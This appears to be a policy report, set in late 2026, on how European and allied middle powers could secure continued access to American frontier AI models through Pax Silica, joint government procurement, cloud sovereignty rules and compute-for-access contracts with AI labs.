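Six of the eight countries in the proposed coalition already belong to an American alternative, Pax Silica. France takes part only through the EU, and Canada is not a member. The United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*. techieray (2026), in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, lists Germany, the Netherlands and the EU among those that joined in June. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) also lists Norway as a member.

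The Pax Silica declaration covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and models. Its members agree to cooperate on supply chains, investment screening and the protection of sensitive technology, but they take on no binding duties. The wording also differs between published versions. The American text, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, refers to "coercive dependencies" and "entities of concern". *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, uses "excessive dependencies" and omits "entities of concern".

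France described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). France and several other countries wanted to know who would run the initiative and whether it could limit the EU's freedom over export controls and investment screening. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join.

On 27 March, member states failed to give the Commission a mandate to negotiate. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reports that France would have voted against. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France disputes that it alone held up the mandate. Greece, Finland and Sweden joined on their own, which increased the pressure on Brussels to sign for all member states.

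The Commission settled the matter by giving assurances about governance and confirming with the US State Department that the declaration wasn't legally binding. EU ambassadors approved membership on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026), and the Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises the EU for joining without a European Parliament debate or a published impact assessment.

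The episode is discouraging for the EU-27 design. The bloc took almost ten weeks after the failed vote to approve a non-binding text, and some members went ahead without it. A joint threat to withhold exports would be much harder to agree on.

The signatories say only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology, which does not guarantee access. The UK, Japan and South Korea had signed six months before the June order cut off users there. In the same month, 35 countries signed a separate statement. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, expresses an intention to expand access to compute and advance innovation in trusted models, but it does not promise access to any model either.

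Pax Silica's structure also favours Washington. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean describes a hub-and-spoke model that combines the declaration with bilateral agreements. This lets the United States draw on each partner's strengths. Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible results, and warned that it would suffer if partners saw no clear benefits. The need to show benefits may give its European members their best opening. Instead of building a rival, they could ask for an access guarantee in return for helping Pax Silica succeed.

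The newer San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November 2026, goes slightly further on security. It sets up five working groups and defines the technology and infrastructure the signatories want to protect. It creates no treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign that week, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 观察者网. Some EU members worried that the rules were too broad and might limit Europe's control over its own technology policy.

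### The American export programme

Washington can also sell AI technology to each country separately. The American AI Exports Program, which the administration has renamed the American SI Exports Program, promotes complete packages of American technology abroad. Each package combines hardware, data services, models, security and applications from a group of companies. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

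On 16 November the department named the first 33 groups. Stan (2026) writes in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign governments from a "menu". Chosen packages get faster export-control reviews, diplomatic support and referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without putting together a full package.

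These benefits go to the sellers. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in its call for proposals that designation does not guarantee a licence, financing or a contract. A European government that buys a package may get its chips sooner, but it gets no right to the next model and no protection from another order like the one in June.

The programme could still weaken a coalition, because its support for single deals lets Washington offer one country exactly what it wants, with financing attached. The private exemption in the example would look roughly like this in practice. The programme may not change much, though, if the deals would have happened anyway, a risk that Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) point out in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*.

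### What middle powers have agreed with each other

They have agreed on much less without the United States. The EU signed digital partnerships with Japan and South Korea in 2022 and with Canada in 2023, which cover subjects such as chips, AI and research. Norway, the UK, Canada and South Korea also take part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. These arrangements give officials regular contact and some shared projects, but don't commit anyone to coordinate export licences or help a partner that loses access to AI.

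As of early December 2026, the eight countries in the proposed coalition have published no joint demand for model access, no common fund and no agreed response to a cutoff. Caroline complains in 2034 that "we never sat down with the Japanese or the Koreans". Today's governments do meet, but mostly in forums that Washington set up.

The Netherlands, Germany and Japan could start by promising to consult each other before accepting American terms on chip equipment, and other countries could join later. This would require little of them and would show whether the three can keep a promise before anyone relies on them for a larger one.

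### Would a larger coalition bargain worse?

There is a good case for keeping the alliance small. Each extra member is another government that Washington could tempt away and that must accept the common demand. Leicht warns that signing up half-committed countries and losing them later would be very dangerous. If each member independently has a 95% chance of holding firm, the chance that they all do is about 66% with eight members but only 25% with 27. Most of the additional countries would bring no supply-chain chokepoint to make up for the added risk.

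But this arithmetic assumes that the coalition needs every member. If the coalition of eight can function with any six of its members, its chance of holding rises to over 99%. Departures aren't independent, as the example of the run showed, so the true figure would be lower. But a coalition can plan for losses by keeping stockpiles, funding second suppliers and deciding by majority. The EU also has an advantage in its trade powers, which no group of eight can copy.

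How many members the group could lose and still work matters more than its size. At present, the proposed eight have little room for defections, because losing the Netherlands would remove their main asset and losing Japan or South Korea would remove the assets that take effect fastest. The most workable arrangement is probably a small core of countries that coordinate their export licences and pool money. The EU's trade powers would be available in a long dispute, and there would be common minimum terms for countries that can't risk joining. This would be less impressive than a formal alliance of eight, but Washington would gain less by getting one member to defect.

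## Using government purchases to secure access

Governments can start buying frontier AI before they agree on an alliance or build any data centres. Their purchases could help secure access in three ways: AI labs could lobby Washington to protect the revenue, governments could write guarantees into the contracts, and governments could learn to use the models. Learning to use the models is the surest benefit, while the lobbying is the most doubtful because European governments would be a small customer by the labs' current standards.

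### How much European governments could spend

Roughly 35 million people work for governments in the EU, including teachers, nurses and soldiers. Suppose that 10 million of them do enough desk work to need a subscription and that each seat costs $30 a month. Suppose also that governments spend the same amount again on API usage, for example on software that processes benefit claims. The yearly bill is then:

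10 million × $30 × 12 = $3.6 billion for seats

$3.6 billion + $3.6 billion for usage = $7.2 billion

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at the same rate. If European governments bought only from Anthropic, their spending would equal about 11% of that annual figure.

| Who gets a seat | Seats | Seats and usage per year | Compared with Anthropic's revenue |
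|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 2 million | $1.4 billion | 2% |
| Most desk workers | 10 million | $7.2 billion | 11% |
| Every public employee | 35 million | $25.2 billion | 37% |

The cost of usage is the least certain number. Running software that works through case files all day can cost far more than an official's use of a chatbot. If usage cost five times as much as the seats, the bill for 10 million employees would be $21.6 billion, or 32% of Anthropic's revenue.

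American experience suggests a lower figure. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) describes an October agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government. The agreement gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount, which should save them an estimated $1 billion. That implies they would pay about $1.5 billion after the discount, even though some 500 public bodies already use Claude.

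European governments would also divide their spending among the labs. If three labs shared the $7.2 billion equally, each would get $2.4 billion, equal to 3.5% of Anthropic's current revenue. The labs are also growing fast. *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, a paper from ICLE, an American research centre that opposes strict sovereignty rules, cites an estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $44 billion by spring. At that pace, Anthropic added as much annualised revenue in about a month as 10 million European officials would bring.

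Demand from European governments is therefore large enough for a government to negotiate seriously with a lab over contract terms, but too small on its own to determine how the lab deals with Washington.

### Whether a lab would fight to keep it

A discount makes this revenue less valuable to the lab. When compute is scarce, a lab that loses a customer paying 60% of the normal price can sell the same capacity to someone else at full price. Losing the European contract would hurt the lab only if it had spare capacity or valued the customer for another reason.

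Labs do seem to value government customers for other reasons. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's access to their products for $1. They presumably wanted influence, a good reference and users who would find it hard to switch. A European government can offer these benefits too, but they give a lab more reason to want its business than to confront the White House.

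Private customers matter much more. The EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services, according to the EU strategy quoted in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026). That is about 40 times the $7.2 billion in the example. American companies already had this business to protect in June 2026 and it didn't prevent the order, so a few billion more from ministries would hardly have changed the outcome.

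Governments could get more for their money by committing it for longer. The American agreement has no minimum spend, so Anthropic can't borrow against it. A European commitment to spend a fixed sum over several years would be worth more to a lab that needs to finance data centres, so a government could ask for better guarantees in return.

### Guarantees a contract can contain

Many agreements between governments and AI labs are not purchase contracts. The UK's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, for example, is voluntary and not legally binding. Leicht considers the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal, which has stalled, the closest existing model for the broader framework agreements he recommends.

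No clause can oblige a lab to disobey a US order, but a contract can still cover a good deal:

- **New models:** government accounts get them on the same day as comparable American customers.
- **Capacity:** the lab reserves a set amount, and the bill falls automatically if it delivers less.
- **Older models:** the lab keeps each one running for at least 18 months after its successor appears. In June this would have left users with something that worked.
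- **Government restrictions:** the lab applies for a licence at once, restores public services first and refunds any prepaid money.

A government should put these terms ahead of a bigger discount. A 40% discount on the early adopters' bill in the table would save less than $600 million a year across the whole EU, and it would give the lab less reason to keep the customer.

### From one ministry to a joint purchase

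A single ministry can sign a contract quickly but has little influence. In late 2025 the UK's Ministry of Justice bought ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 staff, which at $30 a seat a month would be worth $900,000 a year. Larger ministries can get more. The French armed forces' framework agreement with Mistral, announced in January 2026, covers the whole ministry and several research bodies and keeps the models on French-controlled infrastructure.

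**National framework agreements** settle the price and terms once, and each public body then places its own orders. In June 2026, California obtained Claude for all state agencies at half price (Constantin, 2026, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*). It did so even though the federal government had labelled Anthropic a security risk. A European government would have less freedom, because EU law normally requires competition for such contracts and limits frameworks to four years. A public contract also covers only public bodies, so companies would need a separate promise of access from the lab.

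In Germany's best-known arrangement, the software company SAP is offering OpenAI's models to the public sector as "OpenAI for Germany", which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A German supplier can take responsibility for complying with local law and providing support, but the service still relies on two American companies.

**Joint European purchasing** would prevent labs from playing governments off against each other. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (June 2026) would let the Commission buy AI systems for national authorities or resell them. At least two member states would have to sign up first. Norway could join without a new treaty, since the proposal is open to members of the European Free Trade Association and EU candidate countries. The UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea would need another route.

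The law won't help soon, because the Commission was aiming for adoption at the end of 2027, according to ICLE, and it would apply a year later. Until then, governments can use existing rules on joint procurement, but the amounts so far are modest. The Commission's tender for sovereign cloud services this spring was worth up to €180 million over six years.

Brookings proposes that middle powers make binding commitments to buy from each other, mainly industrial AI for hospitals, power grids and railways. Their suppliers would gain customers, revenue to borrow against and operating data. This is a sensible way to build alternatives, but the spending would not make American labs value Europe as a customer.

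**Advance commitments** are agreements to buy computing capacity that doesn't exist yet. The clearest European case is Mistral's sale of "European Compute Units" in August (The Next Web, *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*). The buyers are the shipping group CMA CGM, the French state's Caisse des Dépôts, Capgemini, Amadeus and ASML, and they can't leave the deal for around five years. Mistral can use their commitments to raise money for up to a gigawatt of capacity by 2030, compared with 44 megawatts at its first site.

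Mistral hasn't published the price, volume or delivery dates, so outsiders can't tell how good the deal is. ASML is also an investor in Mistral, and Caisse des Dépôts is state-owned, so the sale is weak evidence of ordinary commercial demand. The sale does show that large buyers will accept delivery risk to get capacity under European control. A government could offer an American lab a similar commitment, but it should insist on delivery dates and the right to withdraw if the lab misses them.

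### What the vaccine contracts showed

The EU bought a scarce product in advance during the Covid pandemic. In August 2020 the Commission ordered 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine for the member states and paid part of the cost up front. The contract required the company to make its "best reasonable efforts" to deliver. By the end of March 2021 the EU had received about 30 million doses instead of the 120 million it had expected.

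The Commission sued AstraZeneca in April. In June a Brussels court found that the company should also have used its British factory for EU orders, and ordered it to deliver 50 million more doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose. The Commission had asked for 120 million by the end of June. The two sides settled in September, by which time most European adults had been vaccinated, largely with other companies' vaccines.

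Going to court was too slow to fix the shortage, and having several suppliers helped more. A buyer of AI has one advantage, which is that the service arrives continuously. A ministry notices within minutes when it stops, and can stop paying if it hasn't prepaid. The contract should specify a measurable amount of capacity and cut the price automatically if the lab delivers less, because a lab that has promised only reasonable efforts can excuse almost any shortage.

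Governments also overrode vaccine contracts. The United States kept nearly all of its early production at home, and in March 2021 Italy used new EU export rules to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. Local factories, rather than joint purchasing, protected the EU from this, which is an argument for combining AI purchases with local data centres.

Buyers can also commit to too much. Pfizer sued Poland and Hungary over Covid-19 vaccine doses they had ordered but no longer wanted. AI prices fall so quickly that a five-year order for tokens at today's price would be a serious mistake. A government should commit to a total budget and let the price per token follow the market.

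### Learning to use the models

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Government purchases are necessary for this but don't guarantee it. In a UK trial in late 2024, 20,000 officials with Microsoft's Copilot said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Both trials used tools that are now far out of date, but saving time still makes officials more productive only if they use that time for useful work.

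The gains probably depend on redesigning procedures, which takes people who know both the work and the models. Anthropic is setting up a programme to help American agencies with this. European governments could buy similar help, but their own staff should write the tests and instructions, because otherwise much of the knowledge will leave with the supplier.

Skill in using AI also makes a cutoff more damaging, because an office that has rebuilt its work around AI can't easily go back. But much of that skill, unlike a discount, carries over to another model.

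### The cloud sovereignty levels

Some officials are negotiating for access to American models while others are writing rules that may stop ministries from using them. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels. A model rented through an API would probably count as one of these services.

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American frontier model qualify? |
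|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government | Probably |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU as well; an outside audit; protection from foreign data access, sanctions and trade controls | Doubtful after the June order |
| 3 | European ownership and control, or a provider from an approved country | Only if a European company ran it or the EU approved the United States |
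| 4 | European ownership without exceptions, and control over all software components | No |

The last column is a judgement, since no authority has applied the levels yet. Level 1 would be the minimum for nearly all public bodies. Each member state would assess which activities matter for public order, in areas such as health, energy, justice and defence, and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. A body using a service that doesn't meet its required level would have at most 12 months to switch.

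Under the proposal's exceptions, an authority could buy an unrecognised service if no reasonable alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost far too much. A cyber agency that needs the best model could probably use the first exception. It would need test results showing that weaker models aren't good enough, because an authority may not rule out alternatives by writing the tender too narrowly.

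The Commission already uses a similar scale in its own purchases. ICLE reports that three of the four winners of the Commission's cloud tender reached a level at which no one outside the EU can block the service. The fourth, which relies on a joint venture between France's Thales and Google Cloud, reached only the next level down. Just one of the four appears in the top three tiers of an independent ranking of AI data-centre providers, so the services that are hardest to block are not always good at running AI.

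### A possible trade over level 3

Level 3 could give Europe something to offer Washington. The Commission could approve a foreign country's providers if that country has no power to make them disrupt their service and doesn't impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The June order showed that the United States fails this test. If Washington legally exempted European public bodies from such orders, the EU could open more of its public market in return. The proposal requires the Commission to amend, suspend or repeal the approval once a country no longer qualifies, so the EU could respond if the United States broke the deal.

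Other obstacles are that the United States would have to limit its access to data held by cloud companies and give European providers equal treatment in its own public purchasing. The Commission might therefore need to change the proposal to allow a narrower exemption. The time to seek one is now, while the bill is still going through Parliament and the Council.

### Scoring, politics and personal data

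For innovative cloud and AI purchases, authorities would also have to give points for a bidder's contribution to Europe's technology industry. Inside Global Tech puts the suggested maximum at 15 points out of 120, so an American lab with a clearly better model could still win. Member states would also aim to give at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies, which would leave less for frontier labs.

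Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far or not far enough. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of a technology industry association. Irion and Warso (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the proposal to preserve the status quo, partly because so few activities would meet the public-order test. Its effect will depend largely on how strictly each government assesses its own services. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports pressure in Parliament to reduce reliance on foreign clouds.

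Data-protection law already applies to these purchases. Public bodies can send personal data to certified American companies under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, but EU judges struck down both of its predecessors. American authorities can also demand data that US companies store in Europe. These problems can take a long time to fix. The EU's data-protection supervisor found in March 2024 that the Commission's own use of Microsoft 365 broke the rules, and did not close the case until July 2025.

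Any contract signed in 2027 should therefore let the government leave without penalty if the law changes. It should keep personal data in Europe, forbid training on it and limit how long the lab stores it. The 30-day data retention for Mythos models would be an obstacle.

### Does buying American AI deepen the dependence?

Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) make the most serious case against this approach in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They argue that more European demand for frontier AI means more business for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The best models are proprietary, and their developers sell them through the cloud companies that supply their capital and compute. The revenue then helps pay for the next generation of models.

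European clouds can't compete for this business because they can offer only open-weight models. The largest of these need expensive dedicated chips, which would sit idle until customers arrived. Most European providers therefore offer smaller or older models, so customers go elsewhere and the providers never get the demand that would justify the chips. When Kaltheuner and Saari wrote in June, the largest model offered by the German provider IONOS dated from mid-2024.

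Public investment in compute doesn't automatically solve this. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, uses the term "handover blindness" for policies that support training models on European public supercomputers but don't account for the fact that American clouds will then run them. Even new European data centres for inference may serve American labs, the only customers large enough to fill them.

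The mechanism is real, and the Commission's figures are consistent with it. European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies hold over 70%. But if government demand is too small to give Europe much influence over the labs, it is also too small to make American clouds much more dominant. The greater danger is that ministries become unable to switch away from American providers.

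### Testing the remedies

Interchangeable models protect against a price rise only if the ministry can switch between them in practice. It should keep its instructions, documents and test cases outside the lab's products and regularly run real work on a second model.

**Portable software** is hard to achieve. From 12 January 2027 the EU's Data Act bans cloud providers from charging customers to switch. But Kaltheuner and Saari warn that switching may still be impractical even with perfect technical compatibility, because customers also rely on the provider's databases, security tools and contracts. The buyer should specify portability before building a system, and pay the supplier in full only after a successful trial move to another provider.

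Buying from several suppliers protects access only if the same event can't cut them all off. An outage at one American cloud provider could disrupt every lab that relies on it, and the US government could restrict several American labs at once. At least one supplier should therefore run an open-weight model on European infrastructure. Mistral now plans to host other developers' open models, starting with the Chinese GLM-5.2, and in June Scaleway offered a model that had been near the frontier in late 2025.

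Dividing orders among labs also weakens the buyer's bargaining position, because each lab has less to lose. Governments can limit this by negotiating together but buying separately. They could agree on one set of terms and a total budget, then each year shift part of the money to the labs that kept their promises.

They could also commit perhaps a tenth of their usage budget to open models on European clouds. In the example with 10 million seats, that would be $360 million a year. This would give providers a reason to buy chips before customers arrive, though it wouldn't pay for a frontier lab. Providers should have to compete for the money, and ministries should be free to use a better model where the work needs one.

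## Trading data-centre capacity for access

European governments would be small customers for AI labs, but they could help with a bigger problem, the labs' shortage of compute. A country that could open a large data centre sooner than anyone else could ask for guaranteed model access in return. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that no existing deal framework included such a guarantee, though he expected future ones to.

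### What each side offers

The host mainly saves the lab time, by providing a site with a strong grid connection and issuing the permits quickly. Leicht's benchmark for a large data centre is 18 to 24 months, and he thinks a lab would probably grant access parity for a gigawatt delivered in one to two years. Labs have other reasons to build abroad, such as local opposition to data centres in the United States and the risk of keeping all their inference in one country. Leicht thinks they can act on those reasons only if the foreign site opens on time.

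The host's money matters less. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's example that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Smaller data-centre builders may be an exception, because many rely on loans they can get only if a large customer has promised to pay. A public loan guarantee could help one of them build a site that would otherwise stall. In the EU, the Commission would usually have to approve such help as state aid.

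In return, the AI company promises access parity and reserves capacity for use in a shortage. The company or its partners may also pay for the data centre. Leicht sees a realistic chance of getting hyperscalers to pay, which would make the bargain much easier to defend to voters.

### Why Leicht would sign with companies

Leicht prefers contracts with companies because agreements with the US government are volatile and tend to become tied to other subjects. The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal was meant to cover data centres, among other things, but in December 2025 the United States brought food safety standards into the talks. A country with a similar deal on AI access could lose that access in a dispute over an unrelated issue.

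A lab has fewer unrelated demands and a more urgent need for compute. Once it has signed a contract, it also has a reason to oppose any restriction that would make it break the deal. Leicht imagines Anthropic and Nvidia telling the administration how many gigawatts they stand to lose, and asking it to exempt the host country or allies in general.

This is a good argument for ordinary commercial access. But a lab still has to stop providing access when the Commerce Department orders it to, so a contract with the company can't replace the exemption that a cyber agency needs from Washington. A government could sign with the company first and then ask for the exemption with the company's support.

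### A lab or a hyperscaler

A lab decides when to release a model, who can use it and where the weights go. A hyperscaler usually owns the data centre and the chips, and sells the lab's models through its cloud. Amazon can therefore promise a country servers but not the next Claude model, because Anthropic controls its release. Google can promise both servers and access to Gemini, because it develops the model and runs the cloud.

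Labs and hyperscalers can also want different things from the same site. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. If a host gave one of them fast permits in the hope of better access to Claude, the hyperscaler might fill the site with its own work.

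Anthropic has started to reduce this dependence through its Anthropic Direct programme. Partners provide the land, power and buildings and manage the site, and Anthropic leases the compute it needs. This arrangement suits compute-for-access deals better, because the company that wants the site also controls the model.

A hyperscaler can host several labs' models and may stay longer than a single lab. Some of the power terms in Anthropic's IPO filing run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A lab could leave after five years, which would end its access guarantee. The safest contract probably has three parties: the lab promises access, the site's owner promises to keep capacity available for that lab's models, and the host country makes the grid connection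 conditional on both promises.

### How scarce compute is

Anthropic's deal with xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, was worth $1.25 billion a month when it was agreed in May. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) report in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that by October the two companies had expanded it to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

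In June SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". SpaceX had a motive to say this, because it was trying to show that it didn't depend on Anthropic. But Anthropic's decision to rent much more capacity from a competitor supports the claim.

Anthropic's filing of 2 November shows that the shortage is expensive. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It attributed the loss mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which costs "significantly more" than capacity under its long-term contracts. Compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents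 a quarter earlier, according to calculations in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

The company has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from the end of September, according to a further amendment on 10 November (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Some of this capacity may arrive late or never. In the earlier filing, about $213.8 billion of the commitments either carried termination rights or depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, facilities or permits. A host that already has power and permits could make up the shortfall.

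These commitments could also end the shortage. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity even if it doesn't use it, while many of its customers can cut their usage at short notice. The company expects its revenue growth to slow. If demand disappoints in 2028, a new European site will be an extra cost it doesn't want. A host should therefore get the access guarantee in writing before it commits to the site, and the guarantee should take effect when the lab signs the lease rather than when the building opens.

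### One gigawatt, six months early

An example gives an idea of what a host could ask for. It uses Anthropic's figures and makes these assumptions:

- The site opens in mid-2028, 18 months after signing, and the lab's best alternative would open six months later.
- The lab's capacity follows the path that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives for Anthropic, drawing on The Information: 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. The example treats these as year-end figures.
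- Anthropic ran 3 gigawatts on average in the third quarter of 2026, which is roughly what this path implies.
- The new gigawatt earns and costs as much as an average one did in that quarter.

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the quarter and spent $9.9 billion on compute. Dividing both by three months and 3 gigawatts gives the monthly figures for one gigawatt:

Revenue: $17.0 billion ÷ 9 = $1.9 billion

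Compute cost: $9.9 billion ÷ 9 = $1.1 billion

Gain from opening six months early: 6 × ($1.9 billion − $1.1 billion) = $4.8 billion

This leaves out staff and other costs, and it assumes that Anthropic can sell the extra output without lowering its prices.

Another way to value the six months is by the cost of renting temporary capacity instead. The first SpaceX data centre in the deal had about 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts. At that ratio, the 325,000 chips that Anthropic first rented for $1.25 billion a month would need about 440 megawatts, so a gigawatt would cost about $2.8 billion a month.

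Long contracts are much cheaper. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) reports that Anthropic contracted 14.8 gigawatts in 11 months for about $517 billion, or $35 billion per gigawatt. If we also assume that those contracts last five years on average, a gigawatt costs about $0.6 billion a month. Opening early would then save $2.2 billion a month, or about $13 billion in total. This total is probably too high, because newer chips each use more power, which would lower SpaceX's price per gigawatt.

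Parekh values each month gained at $1.3 billion. If that figure is for one gigawatt, six months would be worth $7.8 billion, which is between the other two estimates.

The site would provide about 8% of the lab's capacity when it opened and less than 7% by the end of 2028. The lab would want it but could manage without it.

The gain from early opening would easily pay for commercial parity, which costs the lab little because it wants to sell to Europeans anyway. Reserved capacity costs more, because in a shortage the lab could sell the same compute elsewhere at a higher price. At the revenue per gigawatt above, the $7.2 billion a year that European governments might spend would take up about 320 megawatts. If a shortage let the lab charge other customers 25% more, keeping that capacity for Europe at the normal price would cost it $1.8 billion a year. If the host and the lab shared the gain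 equally, the host's half would cover that cost for between 16 months and three and a half years of shortage, which is a reasonable amount of insurance in a five-year contract.

It would not buy a copy of the weights. If somebody stole that copy, the lab could lose far more than $13 billion, because its business depends on being the only seller of its models.

The example also depends heavily on the six months. If Texas or the Gulf could open a site just as soon, the host would have no speed advantage to offer. If two European countries bid against each other, the lab would get most of the gain, so the minimum terms agreed within an alliance should also cover hosting contracts.

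### A draft contract

The lab gets most of its extra profit in the first six months, but the host needs access for years. The contract therefore has to give the lab reasons to keep its promises later on.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Parity | The lab will offer users in the host country and the rest of the EU every model it sells generally in the United States, on the same day, at the same price and with the same limits. |
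| Reserved capacity | Whenever the lab rations use, it will keep 320 megawatts of the site, or equal capacity elsewhere, for these users. |
| Notice | The lab will give 12 months' notice before it ends or reduces service for commercial reasons. If a government orders it to stop, it will inform the host as soon as the law allows. |
| Exemptions | The lab will keep a licence application for these users ready, file it within one working day of an order and pursue it until it gets a decision. |
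| Payment for lost access | The lab will pay a fixed sum for each day without access, even if a government order is the cause. |
| Step-in rights | After 30 days without access, the host may appoint an operator to run the building and chips until service returns. The lab will erase its weights and data first. |
| Custody of weights | The lab holds the encryption keys. Nobody may copy the weights or move them off the site without its written consent. |

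The parity term is the least controversial. Forethought, a research group, also argues that middle powers should insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get. The full contract should define "the same model" by its speed and safeguards as well as its name, or the lab could sell Europeans a weaker version. The lab will want an exception for launches that European regulators delay, which is fair if it covers only delays the law requires.

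The notice term protects users against commercial decisions, but it can't do much about a government order. Anthropic had only 90 minutes to respond to one in June. The host should refuse a notice period close to the 90 days in the SpaceX contract, because a ministry can't replace its main AI supplier in three months.

If a company breaks a contract because its own government left it no lawful choice, a court may excuse it. The contract should therefore treat the payment as a price adjustment that is due whether or not anyone is at fault. The host should also be able to collect the money easily, because a lab that rents nearly everything owns little in Europe that a court could seize. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet.

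One solution is for the lab to put money in a European escrow account, held by a neutral third party, and get it back in stages. If the lab deposited $1 billion, about a fifth of the low estimate of its gain, and recovered it evenly over five years of uninterrupted access, each day without access would cost it about $550,000, and an 18-day outage about $10 million. That would pay for some emergency work by the host's hospitals and ministries, but it's too little to affect a decision in Washington. The lab would refuse to sign if the penalty were much larger, since it can't control what its government does.

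**Step-in rights** are common in public infrastructure contracts, where they let an authority or a lender take over a failing project. Here the lab can't grant them alone, because other companies own the building and the chips. Those companies and their lenders would all have to sign, and they would expect the new operator to keep paying the rent. In the example, the rent is about $600 million a month at the long-contract price. A host that can't afford this should ask to take over only part of the site.

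### How US law reaches a data centre in Europe

US export law can affect the company, the chips and the weights separately.

An American company must obey US export controls wherever its servers are. Putting a European subsidiary in charge of the site wouldn't secure access, because the American parent normally provides the model, software and senior engineers. The subsidiary might be able to keep the machines running, but it couldn't promise to maintain the service against the parent's orders.

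**Chips** can also remain under US export controls after delivery. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and handing them to a new operator, even within the host country, could count as a transfer that needs a licence. Washington can attach conditions when it licenses a shipment, so the host should make sure these allow a step-in operator. If the host took over the chips without permission, the US government could stop American companies from repairing them or updating their software. The chips would still work at first, but the site would gradually become less reliable.

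Sending a copy of a model's weights to a European server is itself an export, so the Commerce Department could restrict it without the disputed argument it relied on in June. The repeal of the Diffusion Rule removed the general licence requirement for weights, but the department could impose a requirement on a single company within hours by sending another letter. The letter could also cover moving the copy to a second country or giving it to another company in the country where it is stored.

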